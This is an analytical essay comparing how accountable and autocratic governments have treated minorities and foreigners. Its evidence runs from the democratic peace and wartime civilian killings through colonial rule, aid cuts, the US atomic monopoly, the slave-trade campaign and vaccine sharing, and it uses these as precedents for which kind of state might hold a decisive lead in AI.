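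In remarks reposted by China India Connections (2013), Sen said that South Korea and Taiwan had been lucky in their rulers, while North Korea and Cambodia had not. China had both good and bad luck under the same party. *The Influence of Democracy on Economic Growth* (2025), from Democracy Action Lab, concludes that democracies have no general economic advantage but that their growth is less volatile.

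This difference may matter more for transformative AI than the average does. Aschenbrenner fears that AI could make a dictatorship permanent. If it did, a country could not recover from a bad ruler as China did after Mao, so the worst that a type of government is likely to do should count heavily against it.

### People without a vote

Nearly four million people lived in slavery in the United States in 1860, although the country had competitive elections, independent courts and a lively press. Slavery even increased slaveholders' political power, because the Constitution counted three-fifths of enslaved people toward each state's seats in the House, giving slave states more representatives than their free populations alone would have.

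The later history of the American South offers some of the best evidence that voting matters, because Black Southerners gained the vote, lost it and regained it within one country. Black men voted in large numbers after the Civil War. From about 1890, Southern states used poll taxes and literacy tests to stop them, and the number of Black voters registered in Louisiana fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 1,300 in 1904. Suresh Naidu (2012) compared neighbouring counties in different states and found that such laws reduced the number of teachers per child in Black schools by 10–23%, with no clear effect on white schools. Elizabeth Cascio and Ebonya Washington (2014) found that after the Voting Rights Act of 1965 ended literacy tests, states began to send more money to counties with larger Black populations.

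Courts did not reliably protect people whom voters feared. In 1942 the American government began forcing about 120,000 people of Japanese descent from the West Coast into camps. About two-thirds were citizens, and most of the rest could not vote because the law barred them from citizenship. The Supreme Court upheld the removal in 1944. In Hawaii, which was closer to the fighting, the authorities detained fewer than 2,000 people of Japanese descent, largely because the group made up over a third of the population and the economy needed their work. AI could remove that protection by replacing workers. In 1988, after many of the victims had died, the United States apologised and agreed to pay each survivor $20,000.

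People without a vote do better when some voters care about them. Grant Miller (2008) found that child deaths fell by 8–15% after American states gave women the vote, although children still could not vote themselves. Prisoners and recent migrants usually have fewer allies among voters, and digital minds might at first have almost none, even if they could suffer. People in a free country can campaign for such groups, as the abolitionists did for enslaved people, but American slavery ended only after a civil war. Dictatorships are no safer for these groups, as China's treatment of the Uyghurs shows. But elections alone are not enough reason to expect an accountable government to treat them well. It also matters whether they have rights that a majority cannot easily remove.

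## How governments of different kinds have treated people abroad

If the United States gained a decisive lead in AI, about 96% of the people living under that lead would be foreigners, compared with about 83% if China gained it. These foreigners could not vote against the government in the lead. Accountable governments compare less favorably with other governments on conduct abroad than on famine and mass killing at home. They have hardly ever fought one another, and they give most of the world's aid, but they have also ruled colonies by force, bombed cities and secretly helped to overthrow elected governments.

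### Who fights whom

Researchers usually count a conflict between states as a war if at least 1,000 people die in battle. R. J. Rummel counted 353 pairs of opposing countries in the wars of 1816–1991. Neither country was a democracy in 198 pairs, only one was in 155, and both were in none. Political scientists call this pattern the democratic peace.

War is rare, and for most of that period so were democracies, so the absence of wars between democracies could partly be luck. If 4% of all pairs of countries were pairs of democracies and wars broke out between pairs at random, the chance of finding no democratic pair among the 353 that fought would be less than one in a million. But many of those pairs come from the two world wars, in which whole alliances fought each other. If we count about 75 separate wars instead, the chance rises to about 5%.

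Later work suggests that peace between democracies is less likely to be due to luck or a hidden cause. Kosuke Imai and James Lo (2021) calculated that another factor could fully explain this peace only if it were 47 times more common among pairs of democracies than among other pairs. Countries also don't usually turn autocratic while preparing for war. If they did, that might have produced the same pattern without democracy causing peace.

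The finding that democracies rarely fight each other doesn't imply that they avoid war with non-democracies. Researchers still disagree about whether democracies are more peaceful in general. Rummel found 155 pairs of countries at war that, like the United States and China, consisted of a democracy and a non-democracy.

How much a decisive lead in AI would affect the peace between democracies depends on why they avoid fighting each other. Some researchers credit shared norms, which might survive a change in the balance of power. Others use selectorate theory, in which elected leaders lose office if they lose wars, so they choose wars they expect to win and then fight hard. This makes another democracy an unattractive target. Dan Reiter and Allan Stam found that democracies won about 93% of the wars they started, compared with about 60% for dictatorships. If selectorate theory is right, a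 weak country has much less protection, and a decisive lead would make every other country weak by comparison, including the democracies.

### Killing civilians in war

In *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures*, Downes (2006) studied wars between states from 1816 to 2003 and identified two main reasons why armies deliberately attack civilians. Some governments become desperate in a long war of attrition and hope that hurting civilians will make the enemy give up, as Britain did when it blockaded Germany's food supply in the First World War. Others want to annex territory and drive out or kill the people living there.

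Both democracies and autocracies can become desperate in war. Downes (2007), in *Restraint or Propellant?*, found that democracies were significantly more likely than other states to kill over 50,000 noncombatants in a war. In wars of attrition, they killed about as many as autocracies did, and perhaps more. Elected leaders may be especially keen to end a war quickly when their own voters are dying in it. Downes found no sign that democracies had killed fewer civilians in more recent wars.

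In a 2006 study of wars between states from 1900 to 2003, Benjamin Valentino, Paul Huth and Sarah Croco found that regime type made no clear difference to the number of civilians a state killed. States that had signed the Hague or Geneva conventions killed no fewer civilians than states that hadn't, and this was true of democratic signatories too. Long wars, guerrilla wars and wars for large aims were the deadliest for civilians. The disagreement with Downes may come partly from method. In his 2006 study, Downes recorded whether a state had targeted civilians at all and left out states that lacked the means to do it, while Valentino and his colleagues estimated how many civilians each state had killed.

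Those numbers are rough. Strachan (2008) observes in *Victims of War* that historians know the military deaths of the First World War to the nearest million, but don't know the civilian deaths even that precisely. A small difference between regime types could easily go undetected in such data. Still, neither study supports the idea that democracies have generally spared foreign civilians.

A large lead in AI would remove one of the two motives for killing civilians in war, which is desperation to win. In *Targeting Civilians in War*, Downes points out that American-led forces did not set out to kill civilians in the Gulf War of 1991 or the invasion of Iraq in 2003, because they could win quickly without doing so. A state with a large lead in AI might be able to win that way against any opponent. The motive of conquest would remain, and autocracies have the worse record of killing civilians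 for that reason. Nazi Germany and imperial Japan killed many millions of people in lands they meant to rule.

Both authoritarian and elected governments have also waged recent wars in which many civilians died. By late 2025, the United Nations had confirmed more than 14,000 civilian deaths in Ukraine since Russia's invasion, and believed the true number was much higher. *War Unbound* (Hathaway, 2024) reports that the offensive in Gaza by Israel, which has an elected government, had killed more than 30,000 people by March 2024, an estimated two-thirds of them women and children. However, democracies seem to have treated prisoners of war less harshly on average, which counts in their favour when judging how humane they are.

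### What American voters would accept

In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, Sagan and Valentino (2017) tested whether Americans had come to reject the kind of bombing that most Americans approved of in 1945. In July 2015 they gave a representative sample different versions of an invented news story. In the story, Iran had attacked an American warship, Congress had declared war, and the president could march on Tehran, losing 20,000 soldiers, or bomb an Iranian city in the hope of ending the war.

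| What the president could do instead of invading | Share who preferred it |
|---|---|
| Nuclear strike killing 100,000 civilians | 56% |
| Nuclear strike killing 2 million civilians | Almost half |
| Conventional bombing killing 100,000 civilians | 67% |
| Nuclear strike killing 100,000, with a peace deal also on offer | 40% |

The first and third figures come from the researchers' own summary in *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?* (2020). Washington Monthly's *Nuclear Testing* reports that 59% would have approved afterwards of the strike that killed two million. Perhaps the most troubling result is the one with the peace deal, which would have let Iran's supreme leader stay as a spiritual figure without political power. Even with that offer, 40% still chose the bomb, though they no longer needed it to save the soldiers. Preble (2017), in *How Americans Feel About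 Going to (Nuclear) War*, saw this as evidence of a wish for revenge.

Critics think the experiment gave people too few options. *The Stopping Power of Norms* (Carpenter and Montgomery, 2020) repeated a key part of it with changes. When people could answer in their own words, most rejected both options and wanted negotiation, withdrawal or attacks on military targets, according to UMass Amherst's *Americans Would Oppose War Crimes in a War with Iran*. Over 80% agreed that armies should never attack civilians. Support for bombing the city also fell sharply when people had to think about law and ethics first. These results are a good reason to doubt the original experiment's exact percentages. But a president who wanted to bomb a city probably wouldn't start by raising legal and ethical concerns with voters, so much would depend on whether journalists, generals and Congress raised them.

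*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports a larger version, with 2,957 Americans surveyed online in 2024. It found less support for nuclear strikes overall, with about 70% of all choices going to the ground war. The share who preferred a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 Iranians rose from 14% when the story gave no figure for American deaths to 50% when it predicted 40,000. Among people whose only nuclear option at first was a strike that would kill two million, support for using a nuclear weapon rose from 28% to 40% once the researchers added a strike that would kill 100,000.

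If robots did the fighting, fewer of a democracy's soldiers would be at risk. Its voters might then see less reason to kill foreign civilians to save soldiers' lives, but also less reason to oppose the war.

American attitudes are not unusual among democracies. In *Kettles of Hawks* (2022), Dill, Sagan and Valentino asked people in four countries similar questions. They found that Israelis were the most willing to use nuclear weapons or kill civilians, the French were about as willing as Americans, and the British were the least willing. The study included no autocracy, so it cannot show whether people in democracies are crueller or kinder than people in autocracies.

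The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. In a poll two months later, the Institute for Global Affairs' *How Americans View the Iran War* (2026) found that 55% of Americans thought striking electricity, fuel or water systems used mainly by civilians would be morally unacceptable, and 62% opposed a ground invasion. These answers are milder than those in the 2015 experiment, but the war had not forced Americans to choose between the lives of 20,000 of their soldiers and an Iranian city, as the experiment did. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Majority of Americans Say Congress' Approval Needed for US Strikes in Iran* found only about half in favour of air strikes on nuclear sites, both before and after the bombing started, so a president can evidently start a war without the support of most voters.

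### Wars that voters do not see

Voters can't punish a government for actions they don't know about. In *Covert Regime Change* (2018), the political scientist Lindsey O'Rourke used archives to list every American attempt to replace a foreign government during the Cold War. *Rule by Secrecy* (2026), a review on the campaigning site Antiwar.com, gives her total as 70 between 1947 and 1989, of which 64 were covert. The methods ranged from paying political parties to arming rebels and plotting assassinations. Only 39% of the covert attempts succeeded, according to War on the Rocks, and most of the successes were in countries already allied to the United States, such as France and Italy, where it helped friendly parties.

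O'Rourke found that America backed authoritarian forces in 44 of the 64 covert cases. In Iran in 1953 and Guatemala in 1954 it helped to remove leaders who had come to power constitutionally. A review from the Mises Institute quotes her view that this record undermines the theory that shared norms keep democracies at peace with each other. If American leaders had felt bound to respect other democracies, they would have done so in secret too. Fear of exposure may have held them back in public, and that fear would fade if AI made covert action harder to trace.

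It can be hard to decide how much blame such a government deserves, as the killings in Indonesia show. On the night of 30 September 1965, a group of officers and soldiers kidnapped and killed six army generals. General Suharto blamed the Indonesian Communist Party, which had about three million members. Over the next few months, soldiers and the militias they encouraged killed at least half a million people, few of whom can have known about the plot. The historian Jess Melvin found records in Aceh province showing that army commanders had organised the killing there.

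The historians Bradley Simpson and Geoffrey Robinson have traced America's role. The United States had spent the previous year encouraging the army to turn on the communists, although historians have found no proof that it arranged the kidnappings. Once the massacres began, it sent the army radios and gave money to an anti-communist front, and an embassy official handed over lists of party members. The embassy was reporting on the massacres in detail, so American officials knew they were helping people who were committing mass murder. Robinson argues that the killing would probably not have reached such a scale without Western encouragement. But the army had strong reasons of its own to destroy the party, so nobody can say how many people would have lived if America had stayed out.

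American voters learned little about that help for decades, but they could read about the massacres, and *Time* magazine called Indonesia's new government "the West's best news for years in Asia". A free press can report abuses abroad, but this protects foreigners only if readers care about them.

### What autocracies did abroad

The Soviet Union interfered in other countries' politics too. Dov Levin counted 81 American attempts to influence foreign elections between 1946 and 2000, and 36 by the Soviet Union or Russia. This comparison understates Soviet interference, because Moscow had already eliminated real elections in much of Eastern Europe. The Soviet Union sent tanks into Hungary in 1956, killing about 2,500 Hungarians, and invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968 to stop its communist government from loosening censorship.

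The Soviet war in Afghanistan (1979–89) killed perhaps a million Afghans and drove more than five million abroad. Estimates of Vietnamese civilian deaths in the American war in Vietnam, where both sides killed civilians, run from several hundred thousand to two million. Although American voters, unlike Soviet citizens, could protest, American ground troops fought in Vietnam for about eight years, nearly as long as the little over nine years that Soviet troops stayed in Afghanistan.

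Divided Germany gives a clearer contrast, because both superpowers had complete control over people they had just defeated. West Germans elected a national parliament in 1949, although the Western allies kept some powers until 1955. East Germans had no free national election until 1990. The United States, the accountable government of the two, gave up much of its control within a few years, but it also wanted West Germany as an ally against the Soviet Union.

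China's largest attack on another country since the 1960s was its invasion of Vietnam in February 1979. Vietnam had just overthrown the Khmer Rouge, who had killed well over a million Cambodians, and Deng Xiaoping wanted to punish it. More than 200,000 Chinese troops crossed the border. They left after four weeks, wrecking bridges, factories and towns as they withdrew. Tens of thousands of people died, most of them probably soldiers. The invasion compares well with the wars other powers fought in Vietnam and Afghanistan, because it was short and China did not keep the territory it had overrun.

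China's support for the Khmer Rouge did more harm. China supplied most of the regime's foreign aid during the killings and kept arming the remaining Khmer Rouge forces for years after 1979. The United States voted to let the Khmer Rouge's government keep Cambodia's seat at the United Nations. Both countries were trying to weaken the Soviet Union and its ally Vietnam, and Cambodians had no way to influence either Beijing or Washington.

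### Colonies ruled by parliaments

Colonial rule is the longest test of how an accountable government treats foreigners who can't resist it. The Congo is the best evidence that accountability still matters. King Leopold II of Belgium had to work with an elected parliament at home, but from 1885 he owned the Congo personally and answered to nobody there. His agents took hostages, burned villages and mutilated people to force them to collect rubber. Millions probably died, many from disease and hunger, although there is no census to confirm the number. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, who helped develop selectorate theory, has used Leopold to argue that institutions matter more than character, because the same man passed fairly progressive laws for Belgians.

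Missionaries and campaigners publicised the atrocities in King Leopold II's Congo, and in 1908 the Belgian parliament took the colony away from him. The worst abuses declined, and parliamentary rule was much better than Leopold's, but it was still very far from humane. Forced labour continued for decades, and Congolese people could not vote in any election until 1957.

Other parliaments tolerated extreme violence when colonies rebelled. In Kenya in the 1950s, British officials held at least 80,000 people in camps, where guards tortured many of them. Britain also hanged more than 1,000 people after trials. In 1959 guards at the Hola camp beat 11 prisoners to death. Newspapers and members of Parliament exposed the official cover-up, and the government soon began closing the camps. Britain paid compensation to about 5,200 survivors in 2013. France also tortured prisoners on a large scale in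 Algeria, even though French newspapers reported the torture at the time.

*Most humane of all weapons* notes that European powers were bombing colonial populations from the air before the First World War. Less accountable empires could be even worse. From 1904, German troops in what is now Namibia killed most of the Herero people, at a time when the German parliament could not dismiss the government. Fascist Italy used poison gas in Ethiopia. In both kinds of empire, colonial subjects depended on someone in the ruling country learning how they were treated and being able to act on it. That sometimes happened in Britain and Belgium, usually after years of abuse.

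### Aid

Rich democracies give most of the aid that governments report. In 2024 the main group of donors gave about $212 billion, or 0.33% of their national income. The United States gave the most money, but only 0.22% of its income, while Norway gave about 1%. Some Gulf monarchies, which are not democracies, have also given large shares of their income.

Donors often expect something in return for aid. Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker (2006) found that American aid to a country rose by 59% when it took a temporary seat on the United Nations Security Council, where its vote was worth more. Selectorate theory would predict this, since a leader can use aid to buy foreign policies that voters at home want.

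PEPFAR, the AIDS programme that George W. Bush launched in 2003, is much harder to explain that way. It paid for HIV treatment for millions of people, mainly in Africa, most of whom had little to offer the United States. The American government uses a model to estimate that the programme has saved about 25 million lives. Eran Bendavid and colleagues (2012) used surveys to compare adult deaths in nine of the programme's focus countries with those in 18 other African countries. They estimated that the programme had prevented about 740,000 deaths in those nine countries alone between 2004 and 2008. Religious groups and AIDS activists had campaigned for it, which suggests that foreigners can benefit, even though they have no vote, when enough voters care about them.

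In January 2025 the Trump administration froze most foreign aid. By March it had cancelled 83% of the programmes run by USAID, the American aid agency. On 1 July it closed the agency, which Congress had not voted to abolish, and moved the remaining programmes to the State Department. Congress later cancelled about $8 billion of foreign aid at the president's request but spared PEPFAR, the American programme against HIV/AIDS abroad.

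In *The Lancet* that summer, Daniella Cavalcanti and colleagues forecast that the cuts could cause about 14 million extra deaths by 2030, with a likely range of 8 to 20 million. They compared death rates in 133 countries that received different amounts of USAID money from 2001 to 2021, and estimated that the money prevented about 92 million deaths. The forecast assumes that the money caused the lower death rates, that the cuts last until 2030 and that nobody else replaces the money. Death rates in countries that received more money may also have been falling for other reasons, which would make the estimates too high.

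Charles Kenny and Justin Sandefur of the Center for Global Development used another method, dividing what America spent on each kind of programme by estimates of what it costs to save a life. They concluded that American aid saved roughly 3.3 million lives a year. Losing 83% of that would mean about 2.7 million more deaths a year, close to the *Lancet* forecast. The true number is probably lower because the administration kept some of the most effective treatment programmes, but even a tenth of the *Lancet* total would be 1.4 million deaths.

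Bostrom and colleagues argued that in a very rich world a government's reliability as a giver would matter more than its generosity. By that measure the United States did badly, since most of the aid programmes ended within weeks of a change of president. Britain, also a democracy, plans to cut its aid from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income by 2027 to pay for defence.

China has mainly lent money instead of giving it away. AidData, a research group at William & Mary in Virginia, counted $1.34 trillion in Chinese loans and grants to developing countries between 2000 and 2021, with far more in loans than in grants. The average loan charged 4.2% interest and had to be repaid in under ten years, while a typical loan from Western governments charged about 1% over 28 years. Many contracts forbid borrowers to reveal the terms, so citizens of the borrowing countries can't judge whether the deal was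 good.

Chinese development projects still help the countries that receive them. Axel Dreher and colleagues (2021) found that one extra project raised a country's economic growth by 0.4 to 1.5 percentage points two years later. A road or power station is useful whoever paid for it, and many governments could not have borrowed as much elsewhere. But China hasn't taken over the medical programmes that America dropped. In May 2025 it promised the World Health Organization $500 million over five years, or $100 million a year. The United States, which was leaving the organisation, had been giving it more than $600 million a year.

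## What states did with a large technological lead

Foreigners have often fared worst when a strong state could use force against them with little loss to itself. A decisive lead in AI would reduce that loss further. The closest precedents for such a lead are America's monopoly of the atomic bomb from 1945 to 1949, Britain's industrial and naval lead in the nineteenth century, and the months in 2021 when a few countries held most of the world's COVID-19 vaccines. In these cases, governments held back or shared what they had mostly when doing so required little sacrifice. The main exception is Britain's campaign against the slave trade.

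Most technological leads have mattered far less than these. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* observes that being first with electricity, cars or computers made some people rich but did not change the balance of power, because every developed country soon had them. The atomic bomb was different because a country either had one or did not.

### Hiroshima and Nagasaki

American planes dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and on Nagasaki three days later. By the end of that year, the bombs had killed an estimated 110,000 to 210,000 people, most of them civilians. Historians have long argued about why President Harry Truman chose to use the bomb, though Wellerstein (2025), in *The Most Awful Responsibility*, questions whether he made that choice.

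When Franklin Roosevelt died in April 1945, Truman inherited a bomb project that was already running without the president's help. *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein's The Most Awful Responsibility* (2026) explains that officials never seriously debated whether to use the bomb. Truman only really intervened once, when he supported Secretary of War Henry Stimson, who wanted to remove Kyoto, the old capital, from the target list. Wellerstein thinks Stimson exaggerated the difference between Kyoto and Hiroshima, and that Truman came away believing Hiroshima was a military base.

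In his summary of the book, *What You May Not Know About Truman*, Wellerstein says Truman probably learned the truth on 8 August and had no warning of the attack on Nagasaki. The day after that attack, Truman ordered the atomic bombing to stop. He told his cabinet he was horrified at killing "all those kids".

Nobody can be certain what Truman understood, but if Wellerstein is right, Truman was less to blame than the American government as a whole. Secrecy had kept voters, the press and most of Congress from questioning the plan, and on Wellerstein's account Truman, the one elected person who could have stopped it, did not understand it. The officials who did understand it had already accepted killing civilians on this scale in March 1945, when American bombers burned much of Tokyo and killed perhaps 100,000 people in a night.

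### A monopoly with very few bombs

The United States was the only country with an atomic bomb until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. Its arsenal was small for most of that time, according to the Department of Energy's *DOE Fact Stockpile 1993*. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher numbers, but the department's are probably more reliable because its predecessor built the bombs.

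| Year | Bombs (Department of Energy) | Total explosive power, in megatons | Bombs (Gartner) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 | 235 |

In the first years after the Second World War, hardly anyone in the US government knew how few atomic bombs the country had. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), the fullest study of this period as a guide to AI, describes a war plan from January 1946 that assumed the air force could use 196 bombs, when the country had fewer than ten. Truman was visibly shocked when he learned the real number in 1947. Wellerstein's Nuclear Secrecy Blog describes an air force request, made just over a month after Hiroshima, for at least 123 bombs and ideally 466.

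### Why America did not attack the Soviet Union

Many prominent people wanted the United States to use its nuclear monopoly while it lasted. Zaidi and Dafoe list several generals who favoured using force to stop the Soviet Union from getting the bomb, among them Curtis LeMay, who later ran America's nuclear bombers. The military writer George Eliot proposed that America threaten to bomb the Soviet Union's atomic plants unless the Soviets accepted international control of atomic energy. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, though sympathetic to pacifism, called for America to threaten war because he expected that the two countries would otherwise fight a far worse one once both had the bomb.

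The simplest explanation for America's restraint is that an attack would probably have failed. Thirteen bombs could not have defeated the Soviet Union, and American planners did not know where many of the targets were. America had also sent most of its soldiers home. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that even a limited strike would probably have started a general war, in which the Soviet army would have occupied much of Europe for at least a year. Millions of Soviet citizens would have died, along with hundreds of thousands or more of America's allies.

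Americans were also tired of war. Truman was under strong public pressure to bring the troops home, and an unprovoked attack would have been unpopular. Many officials also saw no need to hurry. One war plan assumed that the nuclear monopoly would probably last until 1956, although the government's science advisers had warned in 1944 that another country could catch up within four years. Zaidi and Dafoe think that better intelligence about Soviet progress could have made a strike more likely, which is a reason to doubt that AI will make the world safer by giving governments better information.

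Other explanations place more weight on American values. Gentile notes that talk of preventive war became widespread after 1945, but that its supporters were often cryptic because attacking first went against a powerful American ideal. That ideal was about not starting wars and did not protect an enemy's civilians once a war had begun, which may be why the United States destroyed Hiroshima in 1945 but did not attack Moscow in 1947.

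Truman's own views may have mattered too. At a meeting in July 1948, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, military leaders pressed him for access to the bombs. He refused and told them, "You have got to understand that this isn't a military weapon." Wellerstein believes that Truman's horror at what had happened in Japan is a major reason nobody has used an atomic bomb in war since. But Truman also approved work on the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. In January 1952 he drafted an ultimatum threatening to destroy Moscow and other cities, though he wrote it in his private journal and never sent it.

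The events of 1950 help separate these explanations. America finished that year with 299 bombs, and the Soviet Union had only a handful. War-weariness was fading, and Zaidi and Dafoe report that public support for a preventive war was beginning to grow. That summer the secretary of the navy, Francis Matthews, suggested that America consider a war of aggression for the sake of peace. The air force suspended General Orvil Anderson, who had offered to carry out such an attack. Time's *Background For War* says that Truman had effectively silenced official discussion of the subject. Weakness explains less of America's restraint at that point, and values and Truman's views probably explain more. Weakness still explains some of it, because the Soviet army could have overrun Europe and American troops were fighting in Korea.

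Any one of these explanations might be enough to account for 1945 to 1949, so the period is weak evidence of what a government would do if only its values held it back.

### The plan to give up the monopoly

The United States also offered to give up its bombs on certain conditions. In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr had urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the project and negotiate before an arms race began. Churchill responded that Bohr was close to committing "mortal crimes". After Hiroshima the idea became respectable, and in March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal published a detailed plan, written largely by J. Robert Oppenheimer.

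The Acheson–Lilienthal report proposed that a United Nations authority own the world's uranium and do all the work that could lead to weapons. Its mines, reactors and laboratories would be spread among several countries, so that none would be far ahead if the agreement collapsed and each seized whatever was on its soil. Countries could run their own power stations on fuel the authority had made useless for bombs. America would hand over its plants and bombs in stages, with the bombs last. Los Alamos National Laboratory notes that the report relied on openness and cooperation instead of immediate punishment.

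The fuel treatment was a mistake because it doesn't work well enough to prevent misuse. Soon after the plan became public, other scientists criticised it for relying on the treatment. The report also left out what would happen to the existing bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe think this was probably deliberate, because some of the report's supporters wanted to destroy the bombs and others wanted the United Nations to keep them.

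Truman then chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. Baruch opened the talks in June 1946 by saying, "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005). His version was harsher than the report. It would have left most mining to private companies, threatened "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for countries that cheated, and stopped them from using a Security Council veto to escape it. It also required a survey of Soviet uranium at the start, before America gave up anything of comparable value.

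The commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, compared the American plan to a card game in which the Soviet Union had only two cards, its uranium and the state of its research, and America was asking to see both before deciding whether to keep playing. The Soviet counterproposal was just as one-sided. It would have banned atomic weapons and destroyed the existing ones within three months, but left each country to punish its own violators. In December the United Nations commission on atomic energy approved the American plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in practice ended it.

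Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin was already committed to building a bomb and would not accept foreign inspectors. Even a more trusting Soviet leader would have faced the problem that inspections thorough enough to reassure America would also have shown it what to bomb. The same problem may arise with AI.

The offer still counts in America's favour, because few states have seriously discussed giving up such an advantage. But the order of the stages meant that America risked little by making it, and by the middle of 1946 both sides were negotiating mainly for propaganda. America was also ungenerous to Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the bomb. A law that Truman signed in August 1946 cut Britain off from American atomic secrets. That year the navy also moved 167 people off Bikini Atoll in the Pacific to test bombs there, and their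 community has never been able to resettle it permanently.

### Steamships and opium

Britain's lead in the nineteenth century was broader than America's in the 1940s. The historian Paul Kennedy estimates that in about 1860 Britain produced more than half of the world's iron and half of its coal, though it had only 2% of the world's people. Its navy was usually at least as strong as the next two combined. With these advantages, Britain could defeat almost any country that had a coast and no modern fleet, though it could not conquer other European powers.

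British merchants had been smuggling Indian opium into China, where it was illegal. In 1839 the Chinese official Lin Zexu forced them to surrender more than 20,000 chests of the drug and destroyed it. Britain sent warships and eventually several thousand troops. The *Nemesis*, an iron steamship, could travel up shallow rivers against the wind and destroy wooden junks that could not escape it. Fewer than a hundred British servicemen died in the fighting, though disease killed many more. Thousands of Chinese people died.

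The treaty of 1842 gave Britain Hong Kong, opened five ports to its merchants and made China pay 21 million silver dollars, including six million for the opium. It did not legalise opium, but the trade grew, and China made it legal in 1858 under pressure from a second war. The British government was accountable to a parliament that could have restrained it, but this did not stop the war. In April 1840 the opposition put forward a motion condemning the government's handling of China, and William Gladstone, a future prime minister, called the war unjust, but the motion failed by nine votes, 271 to 262.

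### The campaign against the slave trade

British ships had carried more than three million enslaved Africans across the Atlantic before Parliament banned the trade in 1807. Britain then spent about sixty years trying to end other countries' slave trading. It paid Spain and Portugal to sign treaties, kept a squadron off West Africa, and seized slave ships sailing under foreign flags.

Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape (1999) estimated that Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade led to about 5,000 British deaths and cost the country about 1.8% of its national income each year. That percentage is about eight times what the United States gave in foreign aid in 2024. Much of the cost came from lost trade and higher sugar prices, so the estimate depends on what Britain's sugar colonies would otherwise have earned. Even if the estimate is several times too high, Britain gave up a great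 deal for people who could offer it very little.

Between 1808 and 1860 the Royal Navy captured about 1,600 slave ships and freed around 150,000 people. But slavers carried roughly three million others across the Atlantic after 1807, about twenty for every captive the patrols freed. Closing the markets where traders sold people worked much better. In 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours and burned slave ships, and Brazil soon passed a law to suppress the trade. Arrivals of enslaved Africans in Brazil fell from more than 50,000 in 1849 to fewer than 1,000 in 1852.

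Public concern explains Britain's turn against the slave trade better than economic self-interest does. When the 1814 peace treaty with France allowed the French to resume the trade for five years, about 750,000 people in Britain signed petitions against it, although few of them could vote. Some historians have argued that Britain acted because slavery no longer paid, but most now think the sugar colonies were still profitable in 1807. Once Britain had given up the trade, it did have a selfish reason to make its competitors do the same, but doing nothing or letting British ships start again would have been cheaper.

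As foreign secretary, Lord Palmerston ordered the expedition to China and later sent warships into Brazilian ports, so a change of leader or regime cannot explain why Britain acted cruelly in the first case and more humanely in the second. The main difference was that enslaved Africans had a large, organised movement of supporters in Britain and the Chinese did not.

Britain's campaign against the slave trade was less humane to the people it freed than its results suggest. Officials made many of them work for years as "apprentices" or join British regiments. Opposition to slavery also became a reason for conquest, as when Britain bombarded Lagos in 1851 and annexed it ten years later. Britain was much more careful with the United States, which only agreed in 1862 to a full treaty letting British ships search American ones.

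### Who got COVID-19 vaccines first

Vaccines are a useful comparison because a government with spare doses could save lives abroad without conquering or threatening anyone. Britain gave the first dose of a fully tested COVID-19 vaccine outside a trial on 8 December 2020. Eleven weeks later COVAX, the international scheme for sharing vaccines, made its first delivery, which brought Ghana 600,000 doses, enough to give two each to about 1% of its people. By the end of 2021 about three-quarters of people in rich countries had received at least one dose, compared with fewer than one in ten in the poorest.

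| Producer | What it sent abroad |
|---|---|
| United States | Almost nothing until about May 2021, apart from some 4 million doses lent to Mexico and Canada; then donations of more than 300 million by the end of the year |
| European Union | More than a billion doses by October 2021, about half of what it made; mostly sales, many of them to other rich countries |
| China | More than 2 billion doses by the end of 2021, by its own government's count, most of them sold |
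| India | About 66 million doses by April 2021, then almost none until the autumn |

These figures do not divide neatly between democracies and dictatorships. China sent the most, but it had very few infections at home, so exporting doses put few of its own people at risk. India, a democracy, was generous for the same reason until a severe wave of infections began in the spring. It then kept its vaccines, so COVAX lost its main supplier. America kept its doses while thousands of its people were dying every day, and became the largest donor once it had more than it needed.

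The European Union is a partial exception, since its factories exported vaccines on a large scale while many Europeans were still waiting for theirs. But it also introduced export controls, which Italy used in March 2021 to block 250,000 doses bound for Australia.

Sam Moore and colleagues (2022) used a model to estimate that sharing Covid-19 vaccine doses according to need would have prevented about 1.3 million more deaths by the end of 2021. The true figure depends on whether countries with few clinics could have used the extra doses in time. Donations later in the pandemic helped less, because many people had already caught the virus.

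Rich governments also deserve some credit for the existence of the vaccines. The American government committed more than $10 billion to developing and buying vaccines before anyone knew which would work, and people everywhere eventually benefited. A government with a lead in AI might likewise produce medicines that nobody else could. But governments still disagreed about who should be allowed to make the vaccines. India and South Africa asked in October 2020 for a temporary waiver of patents and related rights. The Biden administration supported a waiver for vaccines the following May, but the European Union resisted, and governments did not agree until June 2022, when they adopted a much narrower version.

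Reuters reported in 2024 that the American military had used fake social media accounts in 2020 and 2021 to turn Filipinos against China's vaccine, which was then the main one they could get. The military wanted to reduce Chinese influence. If Filipinos refused the vaccine as a result, some of them may have died because of the rivalry between the United States and China.

### How rivals defeated smallpox

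Smallpox was still killing perhaps two million people a year in the 1960s. The Soviet Union proposed a global campaign against it in 1958, and the World Health Organization stepped up the campaign in 1967 under an American, D. A. Henderson. The Soviet Union donated more than a billion doses of vaccine. The United States supplied money and experts, and an American company gave up its royalties on a forked needle that used less vaccine per person. The last naturally occurring case was in Somalia in 1977.

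The smallpox eradication campaign cost about $300 million from 1967, and the countries that still had the disease paid about two-thirds of it. Rich countries saved far more than they gave, because they could stop vaccinating their own people. Cooperation was also easy because the basic vaccine was more than 150 years old and many countries could make it, so neither superpower gave up an advantage by sharing it.

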